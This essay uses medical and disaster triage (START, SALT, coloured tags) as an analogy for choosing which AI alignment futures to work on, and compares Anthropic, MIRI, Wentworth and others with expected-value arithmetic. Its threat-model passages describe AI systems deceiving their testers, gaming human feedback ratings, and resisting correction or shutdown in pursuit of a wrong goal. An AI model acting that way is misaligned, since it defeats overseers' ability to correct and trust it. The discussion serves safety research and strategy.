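# Medical and disaster triage as an analogy for choosing which AI futures to work on

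## How does triage sort patients, and how could futures be sorted the same way?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and how much they would gain from it, when there are too few staff, beds or hours to treat everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. *Triage* (Christian, 2019), a review for intensive-care doctors, traces it to fifteenth-century markets in England and France, where it meant grouping goods by quality and price. Military surgeons brought the practice into medicine. Nurses now use it at the front desks of emergency departments, and firefighters use it at disasters such as train crashes, where they tie coloured tags on passengers.

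Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, reason about possible futures in a similar way. Whatever they do, AI may go well in some futures and badly in others, so they focus on the futures in between, where their work could change the result. How well medicine supports this reasoning depends on the kind of triage, because the two main kinds handle the worst cases in opposite ways.

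### Sickest first, or most benefit first

Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for triage in the strict sense. Resources must be at least modestly scarce. A health worker must assess each patient, usually in a brief examination, and must follow an established plan rather than decide on impulse. The definition excludes cases where there are enough resources for everyone, because sorting is unnecessary, and cases where there are none, because sorting is pointless.

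An emergency department on an ordinary day sits near the comfortable end of that range. A triage nurse assesses everyone and picks out the most urgent cases to treat first, while the rest wait, roughly in order of arrival. Someone with a sprained wrist may wait most of the evening. Waiting prolongs pain and sometimes leads to complications, but patients normally still get treated. "Sickest first" is therefore a sensible rule even when the sickest patient has little chance, because the others can still be treated afterwards. Christian notes that in most well-resourced societies, patients can get care even when their chance of benefiting is extremely small.

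Much the same holds for a bad road accident. Iserson and Moskop write that such incidents stress the local emergency system but don't typically overwhelm it. The hospital calls in more staff and people with minor complaints wait longer than usual, but everyone still receives care.

A disaster is different because demand exceeds what the area can supply, and some people will not get what they need at all. Christian distinguishes between sorting, prioritizing and allocating. Routine triage does the first two. Disaster triage also allocates, which means deciding that certain patients will go without a treatment they would have received the day before. He reserves it for a surge that overwhelms resources or soon will, and he wants formal approval before a hospital makes the switch. The doctor then tries to do the most good across all patients rather than what is best for each one.

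Triage therefore sorts casualties into three groups: those who will probably die even with treatment, those who will probably live even without it, and those who will probably live with treatment but die without it. Medics treat the third group first.

"Will die" and "will live" are shorthand. Christian points out that the choice is rarely between treatment and nothing, or between certain death and certain survival. Treatments differ in how much they improve a patient's chances compared with a simpler or later treatment. In an invented example, a surgeon has one free hour and three casualties. The first has burns over most of his body, and an hour of surgery would raise his chance of survival from 2% to 5%. The second has a broken arm and a 99% chance with or without surgery. The third is bleeding internally, and the hour would raise her chance from 10% to 80%. If the surgeon follows the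 emergency-department rule and treats the sickest patient first, the burned man's chance rises by three percentage points. A surgeon who chooses by benefit would operate on the bleeding woman instead, because her chance would rise by seventy points, even though the burned man's need is greater.

### Where the rule came from

Historians usually credit the French military surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey, who served under Napoleon, with the first formal battlefield triage system. In a passage that Iserson and Moskop quote from his memoir of the 1812 Russian campaign, Larrey puts the dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", although some accounts of French military medicine have surgeons favouring officers and men who could soon fight again. The three-way rule appears later, in 1846, when the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for postponing both the slight wounds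 and the probably fatal ones so that surgeons could concentrate on patients who needed immediate treatment and were likely to benefit from it. A surgical manual of the First World War added the time each case would take as a factor, so one urgent patient who needed hours of surgery might have to wait while surgeons used those hours to operate on a dozen others who were almost as urgent.

The manual's point changes the arithmetic above. Suppose the bleeding woman needs four hours of surgery instead of one, and four other casualties need an hour each, which would raise each one's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. Operating on her for four hours would save 0.7 of a life on average, while operating on the others for the same time would save 1.6. Triage should therefore compare patients by gain, which is how much one more unit of effort (here, an hour of a surgeon's time) raises the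 probability of a good outcome.

Other planners in the same war used the same arithmetic for a different goal. They wanted the lightly wounded treated first because those men could return to the fighting. Iserson and Moskop also recount that when the first penicillin reached American forces in North Africa in 1943, army doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who would soon be fit for duty, ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. Any scheme that ranks cases by gain must first define gain, and the number of lives saved is only one possible measure.

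### The four labels

Rescuers at the scene of a disaster sort patients with coloured tags, without figures of this kind. Lee (2010), in *Disaster and Mass Casualty Triage*, counts roughly a dozen triage systems in use around the world, nearly all built on the same colour code. The table gives the four labels as defined in the *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS uses "minor" where other sources use "minimal". The last column, which matches labels to groups, is an interpretation.

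| Label and tag | Condition of the casualty | Place in the three-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (green) | Relatively minor injuries, unlikely to get worse over days | Lives even without treatment |
| Delayed (yellow) | Serious, possibly life-threatening injuries, but little change likely for several hours | Often lives only with treatment, which can wait |
| Immediate (red) | Needs medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive | Lives only with treatment, and soon |
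| Expectant (black) | Unlikely to survive, given the injuries, the care available, or both | Dies even with treatment |

Four labels cover three groups because the tags show how soon patients need treatment as well as their likely outcome. Many patients with yellow tags may die if left untreated for long enough, so they belong in the same group as patients with red tags. Surgeons treat them second because a delay of a few hours is likely to do them little harm. The labels match the groups only loosely here, since a yellow tag can also go to someone who would have survived without treatment.

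The comparison with AI relies most on the black tag, which depends at least as much on what the hospital can offer as on the patient's injuries. In guidelines reproduced by Iserson and Moskop, the World Medical Association, the international federation of doctors' organisations, describes this group as people whose condition exceeds the resources available and who cannot be saved in the specific circumstances of time and place. Someone whose severe burn gets a black tag in a flattened city might get a bed in a specialist unit in an intact one. HHS still calls for palliative care and pain relief for expectant patients.

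Triage is also provisional. Christian advises staff to regularly check every patient who is not getting immediate treatment, and to sort them again, or "re-triage" them, if their condition changes or more resources arrive. Lee likewise stresses that the colour on a patient's tag can change over time.

### One casualty through START

The best-known procedure for handing out the tags is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). According to an archived government edition of the *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, the fire department and Hoag Hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983. Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *MCI Triage Guidelines* (2007), last revised in April 2024, still use a modified form. START's designers meant it for first responders with little training, who should need 30 seconds or less for each casualty, so one person can tag forty passengers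 in twenty minutes.

Suppose a woman is sitting at the roadside beside an overturned coach. Family Practice Notebook, an online reference for clinicians, gives the order of the triage checks a responder would make.

1. Can she walk? If she could, she would get a green tag and the responder would move on, whatever else might be wrong with her. Her ankle is broken and she cannot.
2. Is she breathing? She is. If she were not, the responder would position her head to open the airway and look again. Still no breath would mean a black tag. A breath would mean a red one.
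3. How fast is she breathing? More than 30 breaths a minute would mean red. The responder estimates 24.
4. Is her blood circulating properly? The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist. If there were none, the responder would control any bleeding and tag her red. There is a pulse. (The 1983 version relied on capillary refill instead, the time that colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it, with two seconds as the limit. A revision in 1996 substituted the wrist pulse, reportedly with better accuracy, especially in the cold.)
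5. Can she follow a simple command? The responder asks her to squeeze a hand. If she could not, the tag would be red. She squeezes, and she gets a yellow one.

Five observations, each with two possible answers, were enough to place her. A green tag takes only one observation, while the black tag, which has the most at stake, takes three: the casualty cannot walk, is not breathing, and is still not breathing once the airway is open. Four of the seven routes through the chart end in red, so the procedure tends to classify cases as urgent. Lee reports some evidence that it does so too often.

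START's five checks rely on a few outward signs that tend to go with gain, because a person can read those signs in half a minute on a roadside. The checks leave out the casualty's age and medical history, what operation she would need and how long it would take, and how many ambulances are on the way, so START does not estimate gain at all. A casualty who does not breathe through an open airway gets a black tag, presumably because another person would have to breathe for them without a break, and nobody at a mass-casualty scene is free to do that. The designers made that judgement when they drew the chart, so the responder does not have to make it at the scene.

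A newer procedure, SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving Interventions, Treatment/Transport), does require the responder to consider resources. According to Lee, an expert panel built it from the best features of existing systems after finding no conclusive evidence in the literature for any one of them. In the chart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, the responder first roughly sorts the whole crowd. People who can wave or move purposefully are assessed second, and people who can walk are assessed third. The responder then stops major bleeding, opens airways, and checks four things in each casualty, including whether they have a pulse and can obey commands. A breathing casualty who fails any of the four checks is labeled "immediate" if likely to survive given current resources, and "expectant" if not. The dead have a separate category. Under SALT, a casualty's category can therefore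 change from "immediate" to "expectant" without any change in their injuries, for example if the only helicopter leaves for another site.

### Futures in place of patients

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. People in the field disagree widely about how hard this will be for systems far more capable than humans, so it may be prudent to plan for several levels of difficulty.

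We can describe those answers as worlds, where a world is one way things might turn out, given what we don't know. In the easy world, the methods developers would use anyway are enough to make AI safe. In the middle world, those methods fail, but better ones exist, and researchers find them only if enough people start looking early enough. In the hard world, nothing anyone could work out in the time available would make AI safe. Only one of these worlds is actual, but nobody can yet rule out the others.

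Easy worlds correspond to casualties who live without treatment, hard worlds to those who die despite it, and middle worlds to those whom treatment saves. A researcher who followed the emergency-department rule would work on the hardest worlds, since those are in the greatest danger, while one who followed the disaster rule would work on the middle worlds.

None of the medical sources above discusses AI, and the table below is this report's own analysis. Its third column lists what would have to be true for the triage reasoning in each pairing to apply to AI futures.

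| In mass-casualty triage | Among AI futures | The pairing works if |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | A world | It makes sense to choose among worlds as one chooses among patients, though only one world is actual |
| The severity of the injury | The difficulty of alignment | Someone can judge the difficulty, at least roughly, before it is too late to act |
| The surgeon's time | Research effort | Effort is scarce, and effort spent on one world is largely lost to the others |
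| Survival | A good outcome | People can say what counts as good, and more of it is what they should aim for |

The later sections test each row.

Whether a patient gets a black tag depends on the resources available, and the label "hard" would too. A world may be hard because no method could ever work in it, or because the field has too few people and too little time to find a method that would. In the second case, more money or a few extra years could move the world into the middle group, just as a second surgical team can change a patient's tag from black to red.

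Iserson and Moskop confine triage to decisions about particular people after a face-to-face assessment. They contrast it with the choices of legislators and administrators who divide health funds among whole populations. By that standard, sorting AI futures is not triage, because researchers cannot examine a future directly. It is more like a health ministry dividing next year's budget among diseases, some of which may never arrive. The ministry could still apply the three-way rule, but it would have to do so without the examination that triage tags depend on.

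## Who reasons about AI futures this way, and what do they conclude?

Since 2022 an AI company, a research institute and three individual writers have each published a rough plan for dividing effort among possible AI futures. All five would hold back effort from futures where they expect it to change little, but they disagree about which futures those are. As a result, the company concludes that it should build some of the world's most advanced AI systems to study them, while the institute concludes that governments should stop anyone from building them.

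### Three scenarios and a portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closest to the disaster medic's three-way rule. The company, which develops the Claude models, thinks making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it divides that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that developers already had in 2023 are largely enough. Anthropic names two of these. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they rate highly. The second, constitutional AI, replaces much of the human rating with ratings by an AI that works from a written list of principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it is possible but takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort.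 In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves or dictate its values, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic says that in an optimistic scenario its alignment work would matter much less, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the disruption that even safe AI would cause. It expects safety research to have an outsized impact in intermediate scenarios. In the easier of these, it thinks researchers could make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI. In the harder ones, it thinks the most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal workings to learn what it is computing. In a pessimistic scenario, it sees its job as gathering evidence that safety techniques cannot work and warning others.

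Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach. As under the three-way rule, it hopes for most of the benefit in the middle group, but it also tries to find out which group the actual world belongs to. It warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The document was still on its website in July 2026.

It gives no probabilities. When readers on an online forum asked for some, Chris Olah, one of the company's co-founders, declined to offer an official distribution. He wrote that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities, and that almost no evidence so far had shifted it. He also explained why the research leaned towards the easier scenarios. Someone who gives the relatively optimistic ones a fair share of the probability, he wrote, might think that work on them raises the chance of things going well from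 20% to 30%, which would make it the most efficient use of additional effort.

Olah later calls the worlds he has in mind medium-difficulty scenarios, which fits the medium-easy end of the intermediate group. They can't be the optimistic scenarios in the company's own document, because those go well with little extra help and leave no ten points to gain. His figures are only an illustration, and he did not estimate what the same work would achieve if the company aimed it at harder worlds. A medic choosing by benefit would need both numbers.

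Olah had two further reasons, neither of which has much to do with triage. Trying the easy methods first gives researchers building blocks and a baseline for comparing later methods. And in many of the worst worlds, the easy methods seem to work and then fail, so studying that failure requires a model trained with them. In Olah's picture, work on the easier cases helps with the harder ones, whereas a surgeon who sets a broken arm learns nothing from it about severe burns.

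Gavin, a co-founder of the forecasting consultancy Arb, sees a further strategy implicit in this, though he grants that Olah may not endorse it. The strategy is to solve the easy parts, move on to harder ones, and use the rate of progress to judge how hard the whole problem is. That inference works only if the difficulty rises fairly smoothly, and it may not.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Olah had sketched a scale of alignment difficulty on Twitter, marked by projects such as building a steam engine or solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 forum post, turns the sketch into a list of techniques. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world). Higher levels build on the lower ones.

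| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique: systems do the commonsense version of what people ask |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that unaided people cannot judge |
| 5 | The same, with AI research assistants improving the methods |
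| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out before such systems exist |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning, the basis of today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing |

The author marks two breaks in this list. The first is above level 3, where good behaviour is no longer good evidence that a system has learned the goal its raters intended. A system able to earn perfect ratings has probably learned to predict what its raters want to see. The second is above level 7, where a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier methods stop working and nobody can safely experiment on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this a sharp left turn.

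The levels are ranked, but the steps between them may not be equal. The author's rough impression is that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big, so quick progress through the first five would be little evidence about the eighth. The post places both GPT-4, then the leading model, and the techniques developers were applying at about level 2 or 3. A successor might suddenly need level 5 techniques. On this view, the field is safe only as long as its methods stay ahead of what the newest systems require. The placements are three years old and GPT-4 is long out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

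At the easy end of the scale, *Ten Levels* recommends shifting resources towards work on misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics, because people can misuse an aligned system just as badly whether alignment was easy or hard, so misuse makes up a larger part of the danger when alignment is easy. In the middle, it recommends more alignment research, along with policies that give the leading projects time to use the results. At the top, decades of intense research may not be enough, and the remaining use for testing is to build support for stopping by showing that the problem is that hard.

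The line between the middle and top groups also depends on what people need an aligned system to do. A high standard requires a technique that keeps working however capable the system becomes. A lower one requires only that it work on systems just capable enough to reduce the overall danger, for example by strengthening cyberdefence or doing alignment research themselves. The post reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, knows of no technique that meets the higher standard and thinks the lower one is enough. Someone who agrees with him will put many worlds in the middle group that someone using the higher standard would call hopeless.

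A wrong guess about the level can do harm. Refining human feedback makes AI safe if that method is enough. If it isn't, the same work makes systems more useful and more commercially attractive while hiding what is wrong with them. The author thinks this explains a long-running dispute in the field, in which each researcher suspects anyone more optimistic of merely making AI more powerful. Medical triage doesn't normally carry this risk, because an hour of surgery on the wrong casualty wastes time but doesn't injure the next one.

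The post also prompted one of the field's few explicit mentions of triage. A reader compared the scale to a chart ranking injuries and diseases by how hard they are to fix. The author agreed that the scale was an unscientific aid, written mainly for people in governance and strategy with less technical training. The author added that, by the same logic, the reader's chart would be very useful "as a poster in a military triage tent", even if biologists and trained doctors had no use for it.

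The remark defends rough charts but does not say that anyone should prioritize the middle levels. Medicine gives it some support, since START also relies on crude signs. But a responder can see those signs, while the ten levels describe what would work on systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can tell the level by looking at a present-day model. The author thought someone might eventually tie the scale to something measurable, such as how adversarial a system is towards the people overseeing it.

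### Affectable worlds

Difficulty can also mean how far people would have to depart from business as usual, which is how *Different senses of alignment by default* measures it. The online copy is anonymous and undated, but the essay can't be much older than the end of 2025, because it calls the funder Open Philanthropy by its newer name, Coefficient Giving. It is the least established of the five texts. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against work that a language model has written or edited, though such filters make mistakes.

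The essay describes five views. The most hopeful is strong alignment by default, in which advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it and a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible. On the semi-weak view, misaligned systems are possible, but ordinary commercial incentives to sell safe products keep companies from releasing dangerous ones. The weak view also relies on normal levels of concern among staff, existing social norms and routine policy responses. The fourth view is that all of this falls short but alignment is still tractable, meaning that targeted research, new but feasible policies and unusually conscientious employees could together prevent a catastrophe. The last is that alignment is intractable and only radical limits on AI development would help.

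The author finds little evidence for the strong view, gives the weak one substantial credence, and gives the semi-weak and intractable views a smaller share each. Tractable alignment gets "a bit below 50%", but the author still focuses on it because it is the most "affectable" of the five, meaning the one where human choices have the greatest marginal impact on the outcome. A medic who chooses patients by benefit likewise looks for those whom treatment would help most. Tractable alignment can therefore rank first when the probability of each world is multiplied by the value and tractability of work in it, even if it is less likely than not.

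Part of this conclusion is true by definition. The essay describes tractable worlds as those where special effort is both necessary and sufficient, so effort matters most in them. But the definition doesn't show that one more grant or law would make the difference, because a problem that an enormous effort would solve may barely respond to a small one.

The author also slides from belief to policy, speaking of people who "should act as if" the world is tractable. This is close to the habit of adopting convenient assumptions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has warned against. Another draft of the essay, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, guards against this to some extent. It keeps most of the investment in tractable worlds but sets some aside for work suited to harsher ones, including monitoring, controls on the computing power that AI needs, and the groundwork for international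 agreements. It also favors policies that would do little harm if the world turned out to be easy.

These five views don't correspond to the ten levels. If Constitutional AI is enough, the world is at level 3, yet it could still need strong regulation if companies skip the training to save money. A level 6 world might need no special policy if customer demand led companies to pay for the interpretability work. "Easy" can mean that the science is easy or that people will do the work without being pushed, and two people who agree on the first may disagree on the second.

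### Leaving out only the easy worlds

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that if this loop works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people will notice the problems and either fix them or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that most worlds in which AI kills everyone are ones where the loop fails, so people who want to reduce the danger should mostly work on those.

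Two ways iterative design can fail were already well known. A sudden jump in capability might leave developers with a single attempt, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth spends most of his essay on less dramatic failures. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He thinks RLHF works in much the same way because it rewards whatever looks good to the human rater. It probably fixes some problems in the short term but makes the remaining ones harder to see.

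In other cases nobody knows what to look for. Someone asks a future model for the design of a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator would not have led them to ask. His real example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health. The damage emerged only after decades of use on a huge scale, so no laboratory trial of the fuel would have caught it.

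His last kind of failure concerns goals that are hard to measure. People can learn by trial and error what would persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is clear on election day, but they can't learn in the same way whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants.

These are mostly thought experiments. They make it plausible that the loop can fail without a sudden leap or a scheming AI, but they don't show how often it would. An obvious objection is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

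In triage terms, the argument only rules out the green-tagged worlds. That leaves the worlds with most of the deaths, which would be enough to set priorities under the emergency-department rule. The disaster rule also requires that work in those worlds would change the result, which seems likely for some of the failures he describes. A company can stop rewarding its programmers for hiding errors, and AI developers could give up a training method that has the same effect. But there might be much less to do about a jump in capability that allows only one attempt.

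*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a blog post written in reply, argues that success is not guaranteed even where trial and error works, so the worlds that Wentworth leaves out may still need help. The author also distrusts the alternative to trial and error, because errors creep into any long chain of reasoning that experiments don't check.

The larger objection is that people's actions before advanced AI arrives can strongly affect which kind of world they end up in. For instance, a tool that exposed a hidden flaw would let engineers start fixing it, turning a world where the loop had failed into one where it works. A roadside responder arrives after the injuries have happened, whereas AI developers are still making some of the choices that will determine how hard their problem is.

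Wentworth still uses the argument. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a post from October 2025, reports that he had recently cited the essay against a plan for building corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from people. The post's author, who had proposed the plan, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful system that is more or less under control and carefully iterate to a fully corrigible one, but still thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

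### When the actual world looks like a hard one

Researchers at MIRI have studied alignment for two decades and think the field is nowhere near solving it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers have large advantages in speed, memory and ease of modification. Superintelligence, which substantially surpasses people at everything, would probably follow soon after. Companies want AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, which requires a system to keep pursuing an aim despite obstacles. If the aim is wrong, the system would keep pursuing it even when people tried to correct the system or switch it off.

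MIRI expects a superintelligence to have the wrong aim because developers don't write a modern AI system's goals. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, and they have no method for checking which goals it has learned. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served its purpose until people invented junk food. Today's developers correct such mismatches by retraining when they find them, but MIRI argues that with a superintelligence they would have to get many things right on the first critical try.

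MIRI considers human extinction the default outcome unless governments step in to halt AI development. Its research leaders put the probability "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. They reached this number by judgement, and they think such a response would improve the odds.

Wentworth and MIRI both expect trial and error to fail where it matters most. Wentworth concludes that researchers should work on the failures that trial and error would miss, while MIRI concludes that AI development has to stop.

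MIRI's researchers expect that there are ways to build AI without these defects, but they regard this as a long-term hope and think it unrealistic for systems in the near future. MIRI doesn't use the ten-level scale, but this view would put the actual world at about level 8 or 9. In Anthropic's terms, it looks more like a near-pessimistic scenario than an insoluble one. The world gets a black tag for the same reason as the burned patient in the flattened city, which is that treatment is possible in principle but out of reach in the circumstances.

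### Where the lines fall

The table compares the positions. Its last column covers only technical alignment research, because most of these writers propose something else for the worlds where that research fails.

| Position | Worlds that need no special effort | Where the main effort should go | Worlds where alignment research would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Optimistic scenarios | Intermediate scenarios, and finding out which scenario is actual | Pessimistic scenarios |
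| *Ten Levels* | Roughly levels 1 to 3 | The levels in between | The highest levels |
| *Different senses* | The three kinds of alignment by default | Tractable alignment | Intractable alignment |
| Wentworth | Those where trial and error works | Those where it fails | Not marked off |
| MIRI | Given little weight | Halting development | Any where developers build superintelligence soon, with roughly today's methods |

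People can put the same technique in different categories. Anthropic counts RLHF as real safety research, partly because the company's later methods grew out of it. Wentworth calls it uniquely terrible among alignment schemes. Anthropic is right to improve RLHF if human feedback is enough, or a sound first step. But if RLHF mainly hides faults, every improvement makes the remaining faults harder to find. The good behavior of current models can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect it.

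There is a similar disagreement about whether to build advanced systems at all. Anthropic believes that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers need access to such systems. It admits that this could speed up the arrival of the technology it fears, and calls the trade-off a balancing act. The benefits may outweigh that risk in an intermediate world, but in the world MIRI describes, the same research helps to bring on the catastrophe.

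The remaining disagreement is political and concerns what governments can do. *Different senses* and MIRI both hold that technical research is inadequate in the hardest worlds and that the remedy there is to limit AI development. *Different senses* expects such limits to be immensely hard to coordinate and enforce, so it rates those worlds as hard to affect. MIRI's researchers think a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe. The two could therefore agree on every technical question and still give the same world different tags.

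## When do the middle worlds deserve the most effort?

The case for concentrating on middle worlds has four premises.

1. Effort is scarce, and effort aimed at one group of worlds does little in the others.
2. In easy worlds AI goes well anyway, so more effort adds little to the probability of a good outcome.
3. In hard worlds more effort also adds little, because almost anything people try will fail.
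4. In middle worlds more effort adds a lot, and these worlds are probable enough for that to matter.

It follows that the next unit of effort should go to the middle worlds.

Two people could accept all four premises as worded and still spend their money differently, because they might disagree about how much "little" and "a lot" are. Putting numbers on those words makes the disagreement visible, even when nobody knows the right numbers.

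### Probability times gain

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, supplies the basic arithmetic. He was comparing AI that arrives within two decades with AI that arrives in the five decades after that, but his formula works equally well for levels of difficulty:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that people will face problem X, m(X) is the probability that one more unit of work on X will solve it, and v(X) is the expected value of that unit. There is only one term because Cotton-Barratt assigns each piece of work to a single problem. Work that has effects in several groups of worlds needs a term for each, so the general version is a sum:

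value of a unit of effort = p(easy) × gain(easy) + p(middle) × gain(middle) + p(hard) × gain(hard)

Each gain is what the unit would bring if the actual world belonged to that group.

The probabilities and gains in the worked example below and its later variations are all invented. Suppose for now that a unit of effort aimed at one group has no effect in the other two.

| Group the effort is aimed at | Probability of the group | Gain in that group | Product |
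|---|---|---|---|
| Easy worlds | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Middle worlds | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Hard worlds | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

A unit of effort spent on the middle worlds raises the overall probability of a good outcome by six percentage points, ten times the gain from spending it on the easy worlds and twenty times the gain from spending it on the hard ones. No single researcher could change the odds this much, so a unit must be something like the life's work of a large institute. Dividing every gain by a thousand would represent a smaller unit without changing the ranking.

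The sum treats all good outcomes as equally good, which they may not be. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note about when to spend resources on AI risk, also separates the probability of a scenario from the impact someone could have in it. But its measure of impact, which it calls leverage, includes how good the future would be if AI did not take over. The note estimates that such a future would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because the faster route seems more likely to leave a few people with most of the power. At the top of that range, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

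Forethought describes the note as rough, but a correction of that size would not change the table's ranking. A good outcome in a hard world would have to be worth twenty times as much as one in a middle world for the two products to be equal.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* offers a partial check on the claim that hard worlds respond least to effort. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most tasks.) The paper models easy, medium and hard versions of the problem and compares the best spending schedule with a constant one. With AGI expected around 2030, the best schedule did 37.6% better on the easy setting, 39.3% better on the medium one and 12.3% better on the hard one. The hard setting also showed the smallest gain with AGI expected around 2040 or 2050, which fits the claim.

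The easy setting fits the argument less well. Better-timed spending helped about as much there as in the medium setting, and for 2040 it helped more (18.4% compared with 14.9%). Perhaps this matters less than it seems to, because careful spending evidently still improves outcomes a good deal in the model's "easy" setting, which may therefore be closer to an easier middle world than to one where AI goes well without special effort. The percentages also measure the benefit of spending at better times, not the benefit of spending more.

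### How improbable the middle worlds can be

The likelihood of the bad cases has little effect on the choice in the table, even though much of the public argument about AI risk is about how likely they are.

Take someone who rules out easy worlds entirely and divides all the probability between middle and hard. If the gains stay at 0.15 and 0.01, the two groups tie only when hard worlds have a probability of 0.9375:

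0.0625 × 0.15 = 0.9375 × 0.01 = 0.009375

The gain in middle worlds is fifteen times the gain in hard worlds, so hard worlds must be more than fifteen times as probable to deserve more effort. A pessimist who gives hard worlds 90% and middle worlds 10% should still aim at middle worlds, where the expected gain is 0.015, compared with 0.009 for hard worlds. If the probability of hard worlds rises to 95%, their expected gain becomes slightly higher.

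MIRI's "upward of 90%" is close to this line, but it is the probability of catastrophe, not of hard worlds. It therefore includes any middle worlds where a solution existed but nobody found it in time. Someone could agree with MIRI's number and still assign a sizeable probability to middle worlds.

The tie at 0.9375 is only as reliable as the ratio of fifteen used to calculate it. If effort in middle worlds gained only three times as much as effort in hard ones, the tie would fall at 0.75, and many pessimists put the probability of hard worlds above that. The gains therefore deserve more scrutiny than the probabilities, yet people publish their probabilities far more often. Olah's illustrative figure of ten points is one of the few that anyone has offered for a gain.

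### Doubt about the hard label

A gain of 0.01 in hard worlds is somebody's judgement, and the judgement might be wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the same unit of effort would really gain 0.20 there, because the problem only looked hopeless. The expected gain is then

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048

and the product rises from 0.003 to 0.3 × 0.048 = 0.0144. One chance in five of a mistake has made hard worlds almost five times as valuable to work on.

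Middle worlds still lead comfortably, with a product of 0.060. With these figures, doubt about the label alone can't change the ranking, because even certainty that the hard-world gain was 0.20 would only produce a tie, at 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060.

However, the two estimates are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. A gain of 0.01 can hardly fall but could rise a lot, while a gain of 0.15 could easily be too high. If we apply the same 20% doubt to the middle worlds, supposing their gain might really be 0.01, their expected gain drops to 0.122 and their product to 0.0488. Applying equal doubt to both labels shrinks the middle worlds' lead from twenty to one to a little over three to one. The contrast in the original table was so sharp partly because the table presented single-number estimates as if they were measurements.

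Some hard worlds may be hard because the problem has no solution. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* mostly assumes that a solution exists, but a reply to a reader's question says that if a problem is solvable with probability p, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if it were certainly solvable. A researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody can align superintelligence should therefore cut the value of trying by a factor of ten, which may still leave it larger than the value of many other things they could do.

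### Crowded worlds

The tenth surgeon at an operating table saves fewer lives than the first. Research is probably similar, and the same post explains why with a model in which people solve a problem completely once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not at all before then. Nobody knows where that threshold is, often not even to the nearest factor of ten.

Suppose the threshold for solving alignment is somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. There are three such steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years gives a one-in-three chance of success at a cost of 900. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 gives the same one-in-three chance at a cost of 90,000. In general, if x and y are the bottom and top of the range and z is the total amount of work, then

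chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

gain from one more unit at z = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. When the total is 1,000 researcher-years, one more raises the chance of success by about 1 in 6,900. When the total is 10,000, one more raises it by about 1 in 69,000, a tenth as much.

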